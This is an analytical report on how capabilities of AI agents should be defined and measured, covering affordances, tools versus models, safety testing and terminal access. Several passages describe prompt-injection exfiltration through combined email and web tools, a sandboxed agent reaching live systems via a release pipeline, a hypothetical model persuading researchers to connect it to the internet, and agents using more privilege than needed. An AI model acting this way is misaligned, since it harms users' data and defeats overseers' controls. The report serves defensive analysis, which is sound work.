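GovTech Singapore's *Elements of agentic systems* has a later version that merges conversation into the multimodal entry, which leaves 12.

GovTech's definition of a capability requires both an action and a tool or resource that makes it possible, but planning and conversation need no external tool. A chat assistant that can plan a wedding and discuss the plan has both of these capabilities by the framework's list, even though it can't book the venue.

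"Tool use" is an odd entry for a different reason. It means choosing the best tool for a task, rather than anything the agent does with the tool. Khoo and colleagues describe an imaginary research agent that lacks this capability because search is its only tool, and an imaginary coding agent that has it. But the later version of the list also includes deciding when a tool is necessary, which the research agent has to do too.

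The definition would fit the list if the model itself counted as a resource. Planning would then qualify, but so would arithmetic, translation and anything else the model can do in its own text. The definition would no longer distinguish what a system can work out from what it can do.

GovTech Singapore's *Why the ARC Framework?* gives probably the best argument for keeping planning on the list, which is that some risks of agents have nothing to do with tools, such as a misaligned planning agent making bad plans. This is a good reason to include bad planning in a risk register, but it doesn't make planning a capability. The register already lists misaligned and unreliable models as risks of the model component. IMDA also treats planning and reasoning as a component, even though it adapted its diagram of an agent partly from GovTech's framework.

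The case for including conversation is stronger, because it can change what someone outside the system believes. It also needs a means, which is some channel to a person. The definition can cover conversation with a small change, by counting a chat window as a resource.

A plan, by contrast, affects nothing outside the system until a person reads it or the agent carries it out. Choosing a tool has no outside effect until the harness runs the call, and another entry, such as code execution or a business transaction, already covers that effect. Planning and tool choice are better described as skills, meaning what the model contributes to a capability, so the list should drop both. Delegation can stay because another agent is an outside resource, and IMDA notes that one agent can call another as a tool.

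Two other entries, computer use and other programmatic interfaces, are means of acting rather than actions. An agent that books a hotel by clicking through a website has both "business transactions" and "computer use", although it has done only one thing. IMDA points out that an agent with a computer and browser can take any action a person can take with them. "Computer use" is therefore more like a general-purpose tool, and we can't tell from the label whether the agent will fill in a spreadsheet or empty a bank account.

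These problems matter because Khoo and colleagues argue that systems with more capabilities are inherently riskier. Planning and conversation appear in both of their worked examples, so listing them does little to distinguish safer systems from riskier ones. A simple count would also give planning the same weight as making payments. However, Khoo and colleagues ask organisations to judge the impact and likelihood of each risk, which partly corrects for this.

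### Affordances

Khoo and colleagues call capabilities the complement of affordances. Gaver's *Technology Affordances* (1991) defines an affordance as a feature of the surroundings that makes an action possible for a creature with the right body or abilities. A cat door, for example, affords passage to a cat but not to a person. The psychologist J. J. Gibson introduced the term as part of a theory that people directly perceive what their surroundings allow them to do, and Gaver applied it to computer interfaces.

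An affordance depends on both the object and its user. A bash terminal lets a model execute code only if the model can write valid commands. Gaver thought that culture and experience only draw people's attention to affordances that already exist. Kaptelinin and Nardi (2012) proposed treating the affordances of technology as possibilities for action that depend on cultural means. Their view suits a terminal better, because a terminal is of little use to anyone who has never learned its commands.

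On Gaver's account, "the terminal affords code execution to this model" and "this system can execute code" describe nearly the same fact, the first in terms of the tool and the second in terms of the system. Khoo and colleagues use "affordance" more broadly, to cover all components and design. That includes the model, which is the actor in Gaver's terms, and access controls, which mostly prevent actions. GovTech's website now introduces this classification with the words "loosely speaking". "Affordance" is clearer when it refers only to the resources and opportunities around the model.

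Gaver also separates what an object affords from what it appears to afford. A pit covered with brush has a hidden affordance, because people can fall into it but can't see it. A vertical handle on a locked door is a false affordance, because it suggests pulling but the door won't open. The agent with the full disk met a false affordance when it tried to delete the old logs and the operating system refused. The `find` command's ability to delete files is a hidden affordance for any developer who approves the command thinking it only searches.

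Some affordances, which Gaver calls sequential affordances, appear only after an action. His example is a door handle that a person can see how to grasp but not how to turn. Once they grasp it and press down, they feel it move and can then pull the door open. Similarly, an agent may list a folder's contents, find a password and use it to enter another system. A list of capabilities drawn up before the agent starts would omit access to that system unless it also covered reachable capabilities, which are actions the agent could take after obtaining further means.

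Khoo and colleagues credit Gaver with the point that several tools can support similar actions. But in the closest passage, Gaver emphasises how such tools differ. Mechanics use many kinds of tweezers, pliers and clamps because each suits a different kind of grasping. Search tools differ too. The framework's controls against prompt injection include using a structured search service instead of a tool that scrapes text from web pages. Both give an agent the same capability, but the scraping tool exposes it to more text from strangers.

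### Other meanings of "capability"

Some authors use "capability" to mean the tool itself. *Agentao* (2026) describes a harness in which each "capability" has a name, a schema and a description, so most of its capabilities are tools. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) also calls tools "ordinary capabilities". *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) classifies safety tests by their "capability envelope", which ranges from text alone, through fixed and open-ended sets of tools, to planning with memory. The early levels differ in tool access, while the last adds planning, which is a skill, and memory, which is a component, so two tests could give models the same tools and still belong to different levels.

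Researchers who evaluate models usually mean competence, which is what this report calls skill. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, argue that people had been testing for capabilities without examining what it means to say that a model can do something. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) offers a formal answer. Let *M* be the model, *q* a question from a set *Q*, *p* a prompt from a set *P*, and *m* a score for the model's response. The model has the capability if its average score meets a threshold,

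E<sub>*q*∼*Q*, *p*∼*P*</sub>[*m*(*M*; *q*, *p*)] ≥ *τ*,

where *τ* is a baseline. The average must also stay significantly above the baseline, and small changes in wording must not affect it much.

Suppose researchers ask a model for a command that frees disk space, using a hundred different wordings, and score each answer 1 if the command works and 0 if it doesn't. If the average is 0.9 and the baseline is 0.2, the model has the capability in this sense. This is true even of a chat assistant without access to a terminal, which has no code execution capability in GovTech's sense.

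*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability, in the sense of competence, as a consistent pattern across groups of similar test questions, because a single wrong answer may come from ambiguous wording or from software that misread the answer. *The Master Key Hypothesis* adds that a capability may be latent, meaning the right prompt brings it out, or absent, meaning the model needs more training. In GovTech's sense, an agent can lack the code execution capability simply because nobody has connected a terminal.

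In computer security, a capability is a permission that a program holds to use a particular object in certain ways. Dennis and Van Horn described the idea in *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (1966), when several users' programs had begun to share one computer and the system had to stop them from interfering with each other. Each computation had a list of capabilities. Every entry pointed to an object, such as a block of stored data, and gave the permitted actions, such as R for reading or RW for reading and writing. The entry also recorded whether the computation owned the object, since an owner could delete the object or let others use it.

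In these terms, the agent with the full disk would hold an R capability for the logs, without ownership, and an RW capability for its own cache, with ownership. It could read both but delete only the cache. This meaning of "capability" is closest to what this report calls permission. "Removing a capability" could therefore mean retraining a model, disconnecting a tool or cancelling a token, depending on who says it.

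Agents often hold credentials that work in a similar way, such as a token that gives access to a GitHub account or a mailbox. Surapani and colleagues argue that each action needs authority from the right person for the task at hand, as well as a valid credential. Suppose someone asks an agent to summarise one email and gives it a token for the whole mailbox. If that email contains an injected instruction to forward all the others to a stranger, the token will let the agent do so, even though the owner authorised only a summary.

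## Does a capability lie in the model or in the tool?

To handle someone's correspondence, an agent needs both a mail tool with a valid token and a model that can write sensible replies. Although the capability depends on both, people who test AI models for safety still have to consider them separately. They often test a model before they know which tools its users will connect, so they have to judge what it could do with tools it doesn't have yet. When developers connect a new model to existing tools, they have to judge whether tools that were harmless with the old model are still harmless.

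### Absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* proposed a vocabulary for this in 2023. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues wrote it at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. The paper's terms differ in which affordances (resources and opportunities in the surroundings) we assume a system has.

A system's contextual capabilities are what it could do with its current affordances, which is close to what GovTech means by "capability". Its reachable capabilities also include what it could do after using those affordances to obtain others. Its absolute capabilities are what it could do with any set of affordances, including ones it could never obtain.

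A model without internet access may have the absolute capability to browse the web, but it lacks the contextual capability. A trained model in storage, with no computer running it, has the absolute capability to act as a chatbot, but it can't do so now or do anything to change that. Sharkey and colleagues illustrated reachable capabilities with GPT-4, which at the time might fail to add two six-digit numbers. If it could browse the web, it could find an online calculator and use that to add them.

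If one of the files on the full disk had contained an administrator's password, deleting the protected logs would have been a reachable capability for the agent. A chat assistant running the same model would have had much the same absolute capabilities, but it couldn't have deleted anything.

Some notation makes it easier to see what a new tool changes. Let *B*(*F*) be the set of things the system could do with affordances *F*. Let *F*<sub>0</sub> be the affordances it has now, and let *G* be the collection of all the sets of affordances it could get to from there, including *F*<sub>0</sub> itself. Then

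contextual capabilities = *B*(*F*<sub>0</sub>),

reachable capabilities = ⋃<sub>*F* ∈ *G*</sub> *B*(*F*),

absolute capabilities = ⋃<sub>all *F*</sub> *B*(*F*).

Each set contains the one above it. When a developer connects a new tool, *F*<sub>0</sub> grows and *G* usually grows too, so the system gains contextual and reachable capabilities. Its absolute capabilities stay the same because they already covered every possible *F*. Training on a fixed body of text has roughly the opposite effect. The model's absolute capabilities may increase greatly, but during training it can do little except predict the next piece of text.

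In practice, connecting a tool can add both an affordance and an absolute capability, because it also adds the tool's schema to the model's input. Sharkey and colleagues count standing prompts as part of the system rather than as affordances. In their example, a model that can't attack a network by itself might manage it with the manual for some hacking software in its prompt, and they treat this as a change in absolute capability. The schema for a bash terminal probably adds little, since models already know how to use one from training, but a long manual for an unfamiliar tool could add a lot.

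Sharkey and colleagues also distinguish what a system can do from its propensities, or tendencies to do one thing rather than another. GPT-3.5 usually refused to write offensive text, but jailbreaks showed that it was capable of doing so. Whether the agent with the full disk would use an administrator's password it found also depends on its propensities. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), also at Apollo, class capabilities and propensities as "intrinsic" factors, and affordances and permissions as "extrinsic". But propensities can also depend on extrinsic factors. Most models refuse fewer harmful requests once tools appear in their input, so a new tool can change what a system tends to do even if it adds nothing to the system's absolute capabilities.

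### A tool that would make any model capable

The phrase "any hypothetical set of affordances" makes the definition too broad. Suppose a program prints the letter "y" whatever anyone types, and we connect it to an imaginary machine that breaks into a bank whenever it receives a "y". The program can now break into banks, so by the definition this was one of its absolute capabilities all along. We could imagine a similar machine for any other task, so every program that can produce any output at all would have every absolute capability.

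The calculator example has this problem. Every reachable capability is also an absolute one, so GPT-4 had the absolute capability to do six-digit addition, but the example depends on GPT-4 being unable to add. Sharkey and colleagues can't have meant this, because they describe absolute capabilities as growing during training, which would be impossible if every system already had all of them. The definition needs to distinguish what the model does from what the tool does for it.

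On Harding and Sharadin's account, a model can do something if there are some background conditions under which it reliably succeeds when it "tries". The model here is only the trained network, and its prompts, settings and tools are all part of the background conditions. A model "tries" to do a task when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task. This doesn't imply that the model has intentions.

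They suggest testing this by changing the input in a way that matters to the task, to see whether the output changes, and then in a way that doesn't matter, to see whether the output stays the same. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, it should give 58 when the 23 becomes a 24, and it should still give 57 when the question asks for "the sum of 23 and 34". A model instructed to answer 57 to every question would fail the first part, so its correct answer to 23 + 34 is not evidence that it can add.

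The program that prints "y" fails in the same way. It would still print "y" if we named a different bank or asked it to leave the bank alone. GPT-4 with a calculator passes, because it would type in different numbers for a different sum. On this account, GPT-4 can therefore add using a calculator. This seems right as long as we keep the qualification "using a calculator."

A harder case is a program that copies each request, word for word, to a powerful agent. If we judge the final results, the program passes the test, since a different request gets a different result and a reworded one gets the same result. If we judge only the text the program produces, it fails, because rewording the request changes that text. The answer depends on where we draw the boundary of the model. Harding and Sharadin accept that the boundary is largely a matter of convention, and suggest that sufficiently complex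 software around a model makes the combination a new model. This is sensible for the copying program, because the capability clearly belongs to the combination and the copier contributes almost nothing.

### General ability and opportunity

Philosophers have long made a similar distinction for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the example of a trained tennis player who stands at the service line with a ball and racquet, and so has the specific ability to serve. An equally good player who is miles from a court, with no racquet, still has the general ability but lacks the opportunity. A model without a terminal is like the second player. It may have all the skill it needs to free disk space, and someone could give it the opportunity in a minute by connecting it to a terminal.

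*On General and Non-General Abilities* (Kittle, 2022) helps with the objection about absolute capabilities. It argues that we judge general abilities by imagining a limited range of circumstances, which may not hold. Someone who claims to be able to play tennis means on a proper court in decent weather, so the claim can be true even if they couldn't play in a sandstorm. It would be false if they could win only with a racquet that played by itself. For models, we could replace "any hypothetical affordances" with a stated range, such as the terminals, browsers and search services that developers ordinarily connect. This would exclude the imaginary bank-robbing machine.

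Abilities also differ in how wide a range of conditions they can be used in. Kittle imagines four people who can each memorise a shuffled pack of cards, but only to music. Marvin needs one particular song, Mary needs heavy metal, Marty needs classical music, and Margot can use any music. All four have the ability even when no music is playing, but Margot can use hers in the widest range of conditions. Similarly, two models might both be able to repair software, but one needs a special set of commands while the other can use any terminal. A single test with the special commands would not reveal this difference.

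*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines capability as the targets a system can reach within fixed limits on work and input. It calls a change to the task's input "assistance" if it reduces the work needed or improves the result. Without such limits, a patient enough helper could guide almost any model through almost any task, and the result would reflect the helper's ability more than the model's.

Two current products illustrate ability without opportunity. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone, with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and Mythos to organisations it has approved for work in those fields. The two share what philosophers call narrow abilities, which depend only on internal make-up, but differ in wide abilities, which also depend on the surroundings.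 Someone who got past Fable's safeguards would not need to train the model further to get what Mythos offers.

### The same model with different tools

Researchers can measure how much tools contribute by keeping the model fixed and changing its tools. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) did this with GPT-4 Turbo on 300 software bugs from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems in popular Python projects. In one version the model had only a plain Linux shell, and in the other it also had custom commands designed for language models. These commands showed a file 100 lines at a time, cut off searches with too many results, and let the model replace a range of lines and see the change immediately. The edit command also checked the new code for errors and discarded invalid edits.

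The table gives the percentage of bugs the model fixed. In the second row, the model's prompt also included a demonstration of how to use the commands.

| | Plain shell | Purpose-built interface |
|---|---|---|
| **Without a demonstration** | 7.3 | 16.3 |
| **With a demonstration** | 11.0 | 18.0 |

The new interface raised the score by 7 percentage points over the plain shell when both came with a demonstration, and by 9 when neither did. Yang and colleagues report a gain of 10.7 points, but they compare the interface with a demonstration to the shell without one. The model could already read, search and edit any file through the shell, so the interface added no new kind of action and only made the existing ones easier to get right. The demonstration gave some of the same help, raising the score with the plain shell by 3.7 points, a difference of only 11 bugs.

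An extra tool can also make a model perform worse. One version of the interface had a search command that showed matches one at a time, as many text editors do. The model tended to go through every match until its budget or context ran out, and it fixed 12.0% of the bugs, compared with 15.7% when it had no special search command. In Sharkey and colleagues' terms, the command should have enlarged the system's contextual capabilities, since the model was free to ignore it. An extra tool can therefore increase what a system could do while reducing what it reliably does.

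Stronger models seem to need less of this help. *SWE-MILE* (2026) describes a later harness, mini-SWE-agent, that provides only a bash interface and leaves the model to write its own commands for finding, editing and running code. That design makes sense only if the model can use a shell well enough. GPT-4 Turbo lost more than a third of its score without the special commands, but developers have since trained models extensively to use terminals. Part of what Yang and colleagues had to build into the tool in 2024 is probably now a skill of the model. Special interfaces still exist, though, and *SWE-MILE* describes several.

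How much a tool adds also depends on the task. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many fields. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web page about the test, reports that Claude Mythos Preview answered 56.8% correctly without tools and 64.7% with them. The tools included web search and code execution. In the run with tools, the model could also work through up to 3 million tokens by repeatedly condensing its context, so some of the 7.9-point gain may come from working longer rather than from the tools themselves.

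Web search created another difficulty because the answers to some questions might be online. Anthropic blocked known sources that discuss the exam, had another model check every transcript, and marked an answer wrong if the tested model seemed to have looked it up. On Harding and Sharadin's account, this matters because a model that copies a published answer is succeeding at search, and its score would show little about how it would handle a question nobody had answered.

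Tools made a far greater difference in a test of 100 real-world tasks involving PDF documents. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Claude Fable 5 passed 29.8% of them, compared with 24.9% for the previous best model, GPT-5.5. Its pass rate rose to 72.7% with an internal harness and 87.6% with Python tools. Tools therefore added nearly 58 points, while the change of model added about 5. Someone who saw only the first score would have concluded that the model can't do most such work, when it mainly lacked the tools.

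### The same tools with different models

The opposite experiment keeps the tools fixed and changes the model. Yang and colleagues first gave GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus the files most likely to matter and had each write a fix in one go. Claude solved 3.8% of the full set of 2,294 problems, and GPT-4 Turbo solved 1.3%. When the models used the purpose-built interface, Claude solved 10.5% and GPT-4 Turbo solved 12.5%. The order may have reversed because they had developed the interface with GPT-4 Turbo. We can't say which model was better at repairing software without specifying the tools.

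ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 100% with its usual safeguards switched off. Because 100% is the maximum score, the test can't measure how much further Astra's skill extends.

Protein design is a more revealing case because it used to depend on specialised software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reports that the company's GPT-6 models can design protein structures and sequences by reasoning and writing code. In one example, a model proposed how a new protein might attach to its target, then wrote and ran a program to explore suitable shapes and building blocks.

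凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the laboratory tests of small proteins whose shapes GPT-6.2 designed to bind to five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and selected which candidates to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) bound to their target, including at least one for each of the five targets. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, reported 19%, although the two figures come from separate experiments.

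The 10.9% measures GPT-6.2 combined with a general-purpose coding tool and several specialised models, so we can't tell from it what GPT-6.2 would have achieved without them. A second experiment is better evidence of the GPT-6 models' own contribution. The models redesigned the sequences of the binding loops in six small antibodies, and 70% of the 182 redesigned antibodies bound. This is probably an easier task because it starts with a protein whose overall structure already works. Binding is also only one of many properties that a useful drug needs.

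Newer models did better in computer tests. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion at designing proteins around a required structural feature, while a newer internal OpenAI model succeeded 43.7% of the time, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese summary of the work, reports that the older GPT-5.6 scored 0.41 at ranking mutations by their effect on a protein's stability, and GPT-6.2 scored 0.57. Some of the benchmark results may reflect memorised data, which is another reason to give the laboratory tests more weight.

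These results make it harder to infer what an agent can't do from the tools it lacks. A few years ago, a developer could reasonably have assumed that an agent without specialised biology software couldn't design a protein. Now a general coding tool may be enough for much of the work, because a better model can use the same tool to write programs that do part of what the specialised software did.

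Experiments of this kind can measure how much a particular tool adds to a particular model, or how much a new model adds to an agent whose tools stay the same. In general, however many we run, they can't show what share of a capability comes from the model and what share from the tool. Suppose a strong model always completes a task with a terminal and always fails without one, while a weak model fails either way. Giving the strong model a terminal raises the success rate from 0 to 100%. Replacing the weak model with the strong one, when both have the terminal, also raises it from 0 to 100%. If we credited each change with the full increase, the two shares would add up to 200%.

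Although the capability belongs to the whole system, the model keeps its skill without the tool and can later use it with other tools. Safety testers mostly want to know about that skill, but they can observe it only through the tools they provide.

### What this means for safety tests

A test without tools can badly underrate a model, as the PDF tasks show. Sharkey and colleagues point out that tests of behaviour can show that a system has a capability but can't conclusively show that it lacks one. Even a hundred failures may mean only that the testers chose the wrong prompt or tools. Propensities, or what a system tends to do, are harder to test because testers need a representative sample of the situations the system will meet, and there are far too many to try them all.

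Developers try to compensate by testing models at their best. For an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI measured capabilities at the highest reasoning effort, which it calls an upper bound. It measured safety at the lowest effort users would get, because that resembles most use. Both choices are sensible, but maximum reasoning effort gives an upper bound only for the tools in the test. GPT-4 Turbo dated from November 2023, and Yang and colleagues published their interface the following May, so tests before the model's release could not have included it. Yet the interface made the unchanged model considerably better at repairing software.

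Refusals can also hide a capability. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful tasks and succeeds at 8 of the other 10. Its overall success rate is 8%, but it succeeds at 80% of the tasks it attempts. Harding and Sharadin recommend counting only attempts to judge what a model can do, though they warn that a few attempts on a narrow range of tasks are weak evidence. Testers can get more attempts by removing safeguards. When SecureBio, a group that assesses biological risks, tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, OpenAI switched off the filters that block hazardous biology questions. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says the model excelled at several tasks for agents, including protein design workflows.

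A test result therefore means little without the conditions that produced it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists these conditions as the means of access to the model, its settings, its tools and the amount of computation it could use. A report that "the model scored 30%" leaves out most of them. Testers can't try every tool that someone might connect, but they can include common ones, such as a terminal, a browser and a good harness for the task. They can also say which tools they left out, so that a developer who later connects one of them knows the result no longer applies.

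Sharkey and colleagues recommend an audit whenever a developer expands a system's affordances. A new model warrants the same caution even when the affordances stay the same. For example, a company might replace the model behind its coding agent but keep the same tools and permissions. The old model used the terminal only to run tests, but the new one might be able to use it to find and exploit a flaw in the company's network. The earlier safety test covered the old model with that terminal, so the company needs to repeat it with the new one.

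Limits that contained the old model may not contain its successor. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a highly capable system whose only affordance is a terminal for exchanging messages with researchers. Its contextual capabilities are small, but if it could persuade one of the researchers to connect it to the internet, its reachable capabilities would include everything it could do there. A weaker model with the same terminal might fail to persuade them.

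## Why access to a command line brings many capabilities

The terminal in that last example only carries messages, but developers usually give an agent a terminal that runs whatever the model types. This is why a single tool can bring so many capabilities.

### A tool whose input is a program

A shell is a program that reads typed commands and has the operating system carry them out. Bash, the usual shell on Linux, mostly starts other programs, such as `df` to check disk space or `python` to run a script, and it can pass one program's output to the next. The bash tool that Anthropic documents therefore needs only one main input, a text field called `command`.

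By contrast, `get_weather(city)` runs code that the tool's developer wrote, and the model only supplies a value for that code to use. If the tool covers 10,000 cities and two units of temperature, the model can make 20,000 different calls, and every one returns a forecast. With bash, the model supplies the code. The shell treats the text it receives as instructions, which the model can combine in endless ways, whereas a search service also accepts any text but does the same thing with all of it. NIST describes code execution as a "plausibly unlimited" tool that deployers can constrain.

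In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks Claude to install a software library, write a script that fetches a joke from a website, and run it. Claude does this with three commands. The first downloads and installs software, the second writes a file, and the third runs code that contacts the website. The session stays open between calls, so later commands can use the new library and script. The agent can therefore do more after these three commands than it could before them.

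Commands can also use stored credentials. Many programs read passwords and access tokens from environment variables, which are named values that the operating system passes to each program it starts. A command that the agent runs normally inherits these variables, even if their values have never appeared in the model's input.

Agents can also write themselves new tools. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* describes agents that save working code as functions for later tasks. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit at ServiceNow, a business software company, by letting an agent with a terminal keep notes and scripts from one task to the next. On the ServiceNow platform, the agent's average cost per task fell by 43.7% and its success rate rose by 3.4 percentage points. On GitLab, a code-hosting platform already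 familiar to the model, the success rate rose by only 1.6 points and the cost rose slightly.

The survey *Terminal Agents* (2026) lists what a terminal gives access to, including filesystems, running processes, logs, remote machines and other command-line tools. All of these are part of the environment bash runs in, so bash would be nearly useless on a machine with no files, no other programs and no network.

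### The same terminal in four settings

Suppose a small company asks an agent to find out why its online shop is slow. The agent has a copy of the shop's code, and bash is its only tool. The table shows what the agent can do as the company changes the agent's environment. Each row includes the capabilities of the rows above it.

| Setting | Capabilities that appear | Use in this task |
|---|---|---|
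| **Sandbox without network** | Run code; create, change and delete files in the sandbox; write scripts for later use | Run the shop's code on made-up orders and time each step |
| **With network** | Read web pages; install software; use public services; send data out | Install a program that measures speed, and look up known faults |
| **With an employee's credentials** | Read private company data; change shared code; send messages in the employee's name; spend money if the account allows it | Read the live shop's records and upload a fix |
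| **With administrator rights on the shop's server** | Read every user's files; change system settings; create accounts; switch off monitoring | Give the database more memory and restart it |

The model, the tool and the tool schema are the same in every row. In the first row, the worst mistake ruins a copy that the company can replace. In the second, the agent can affect strangers, as some did in 2026 when test environments that should have been offline were online. An agent with the employee's credentials acts with the employee's authority, even when it makes a mistake. An agent with administrator rights could also damage the logs that would show what went wrong.

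The company could also grant these things in a different order. An agent with administrator rights inside a closed sandbox can break only the sandbox. For many purposes, it is safer than an agent with an ordinary employee's account and a network connection, which can leak the customer list.

Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, offers a compact way to describe this. Goel, who works at Microsoft, analysed agents that run on cloud servers and represents each one as

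*A* = (*M*, *T*, *E*, *P*),

where *M* is the model, *T* its tools, *E* the environment they run in and *P* the agent's privileges. The four settings keep *M* and *T* fixed and change *E* and *P*. Goel argues that many of the risks come from privileges that exceed the task, including "ambient authority", which a program gets simply by running in a particular place.

Goel tested this on a small scale with GPT-5.1 and five tools, one of which ran shell commands. In one scenario, the environment variables contained secrets, and the agent exposed them in all ten runs. After Goel removed the secrets, the agent exposed none and still completed its task every time. The result is unsurprising because no secrets were left to expose, but it illustrates the advantage of changing the agent's environment, which protects the secrets whatever the model does.

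A sandbox protects less than it seems to if the agent can start programs outside it. Goel gives the example of an agent that can trigger a company's release pipeline, the automatic system that tests new code and puts it into use. The pipeline often has the passwords for the live service, so an agent in a tightly closed container could change that service by submitting code and starting the pipeline. Someone who inspected only the container would miss this reachable capability.

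### Harmless tools that leak data together

The release pipeline is dangerous only when combined with a way to change the code it runs. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes a combination that lets an attacker steal data, in which an agent has access to private data, reads content that an attacker could have written, and can send information out.

An assistant might have one tool that reads the user's email and another that fetches web pages. With only the email tool, an instruction hidden in a message might make the model write a false summary, but the model can't send anything to the attacker by itself. With only the web tool, a malicious page might mislead the model, but the model can't read the user's email. With both tools, a message could cause the model to put a private detail from the mailbox into a web address and fetch it, which would send the detail to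 the attacker's server. Both tools only read, so a check for tools that can change things would flag neither.

If *B*(*F*) is again the set of things a system can do with affordances *F*, then

*B*({email, web}) ⊋ *B*({email}) ∪ *B*({web}).

The leak is in the set on the left but in neither set on the right. Reviewing tools one at a time can't find it, and reviewing every combination soon becomes impractical. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* describes an ordinary setup of five MCP servers with 58 tools. Those tools form 1,653 pairs, and some leaks need three tools. Willison's combination is useful partly because it lets a reviewer avoid checking every group of tools. The reviewer can mark each tool for the three properties and then check whether the whole set has all of them.

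A single tool can also have all three, as a terminal does once it has a network connection and an employee's credentials. In the closed sandbox, the agent might read private files and a stranger's code, but it could not send anything out.

Willison advises avoiding the combination because nobody knows how to prevent these attacks with complete reliability. Software companies fixed most of the reported cases in their own products, usually by blocking the route by which data could be sent out. They can't do the same for someone who connects tools from several sources, which MCP makes easy. Models still sometimes follow injected instructions, so the advice remains sound for sensitive data.

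But Willison's test covers only theft. Replit's agent wiped a database with no attacker involved and no data sent out. A company therefore also needs to ask what an agent could destroy or change by mistake with the tools it has.

### One general tool or many narrow ones

A developer worried about this could leave out the terminal and provide only tools with fixed functions. Bechard and colleagues' experiments suggest that this can make an agent much less useful. The researchers gave agents 729 tasks on three business platforms, such as creating records and ordering equipment. One agent had a ready-made catalogue of narrow tools for each platform, another had a terminal, and a third had only a single tool that could send any request to the platform's programming interface. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed.

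| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| **Catalogue of narrow tools** | 32.9 | 39.2 |
| **Terminal** | 72.7 | 78.7 |
| **One general request tool** | 73.5 | 79.2 |

The gap is partly because the tool catalogues were incomplete. Of the 330 ServiceNow tasks, 210 were impossible with the 83 tools in its catalogue. On the 444 tasks across all three platforms that every type of agent could in principle complete, Sonnet scored 51.6% with narrow tools and 72.7% with the terminal. The narrow tools often let the agent fill in only some of a record's fields, so a better catalogue would narrow the gap further. The last row shows that an agent could do just as well without a terminal, so the advantage came from having a general tool. These tasks were mostly short, though, and a terminal would probably help more with large files or hundreds of similar changes.

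General tools also require more skill from the model. Gemma 4 31B, a smaller open model, did better with a terminal than with narrow tools, completing 46.1% of the tasks compared with 23.4%. But it was 31.4 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro with the terminal and only 13.7 points below with narrow tools. A narrow tool contains some of the knowledge that the model would otherwise need, such as which address to contact and how to format the request.

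A model's performance also depends on how the developer presents the same actions, and the better form can vary by task. Shi, Pang and Li (2026), in *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, gave six models identical actions either as named MCP tools or as typed commands. In a simulated household, Qwen3-14B scored 20.1 with the named tools and 56.7 with the commands. In a simulated web shop, it scored slightly higher with the named tools, 64.4 against 59.5.

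The main argument for narrow tools is that people can understand and check them. Anthropic gives the example of `get_expenses(user_id, quarter)`. A manager who reads that call in a log knows what the agent requested, and the developer can easily block requests about other departments. To judge a shell command, the manager may have to read a program. Lists of permitted commands also often allow more than their writers intend. Bechard and colleagues accept that narrow tools are easier to restrict and audit, but prefer to limit the agent's account. In their analysis of one model on ServiceNow, 97.3% of the terminal agent's calls were requests to the platform, so a read-only account would have limited nearly everything it did.

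Narrow tools can also let an agent do more than they appear to. For example, a tool that stores text can let an agent run code if another part of the system executes that text. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, no tool in the catalogue could reach the data the agent needed, so the agent used its available tools to create a script on the server that fetched the data. The company would have found this harder to review than a direct request.

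A predictable tool can still be dangerous. A tool called `delete_all_orders()` has a fixed function and is very easy to review, but few shops would want to connect it to an agent. For a repeated job with known steps, such as answering questions about expenses, a few narrow tools are probably the better choice. Open-ended work such as repairing software usually needs a general tool, and restricting the agent's account, files and network access is then more effective than trying to foresee every command.

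### When agents choose more power than they need

Agents given both kinds of tool often use the general one when they don't need it. In one of Goel's scenarios, GPT-5.1 needed only to read and write files and had tools for both, but it ran shell commands in four of ten runs. Removing the shell stopped this, and the agent then completed six tasks instead of seven, a difference too small to mean much.

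Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) studied the problem on a larger scale in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*. Their test, ToolPrivBench, has 544 scenarios, each with three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager in the company records. It can use the normal personnel system, which checks the change and notifies people, or write directly to the database and skip the checks. Any of the six tools can do the job, but each ordinary tool fails the first time with a temporary error.

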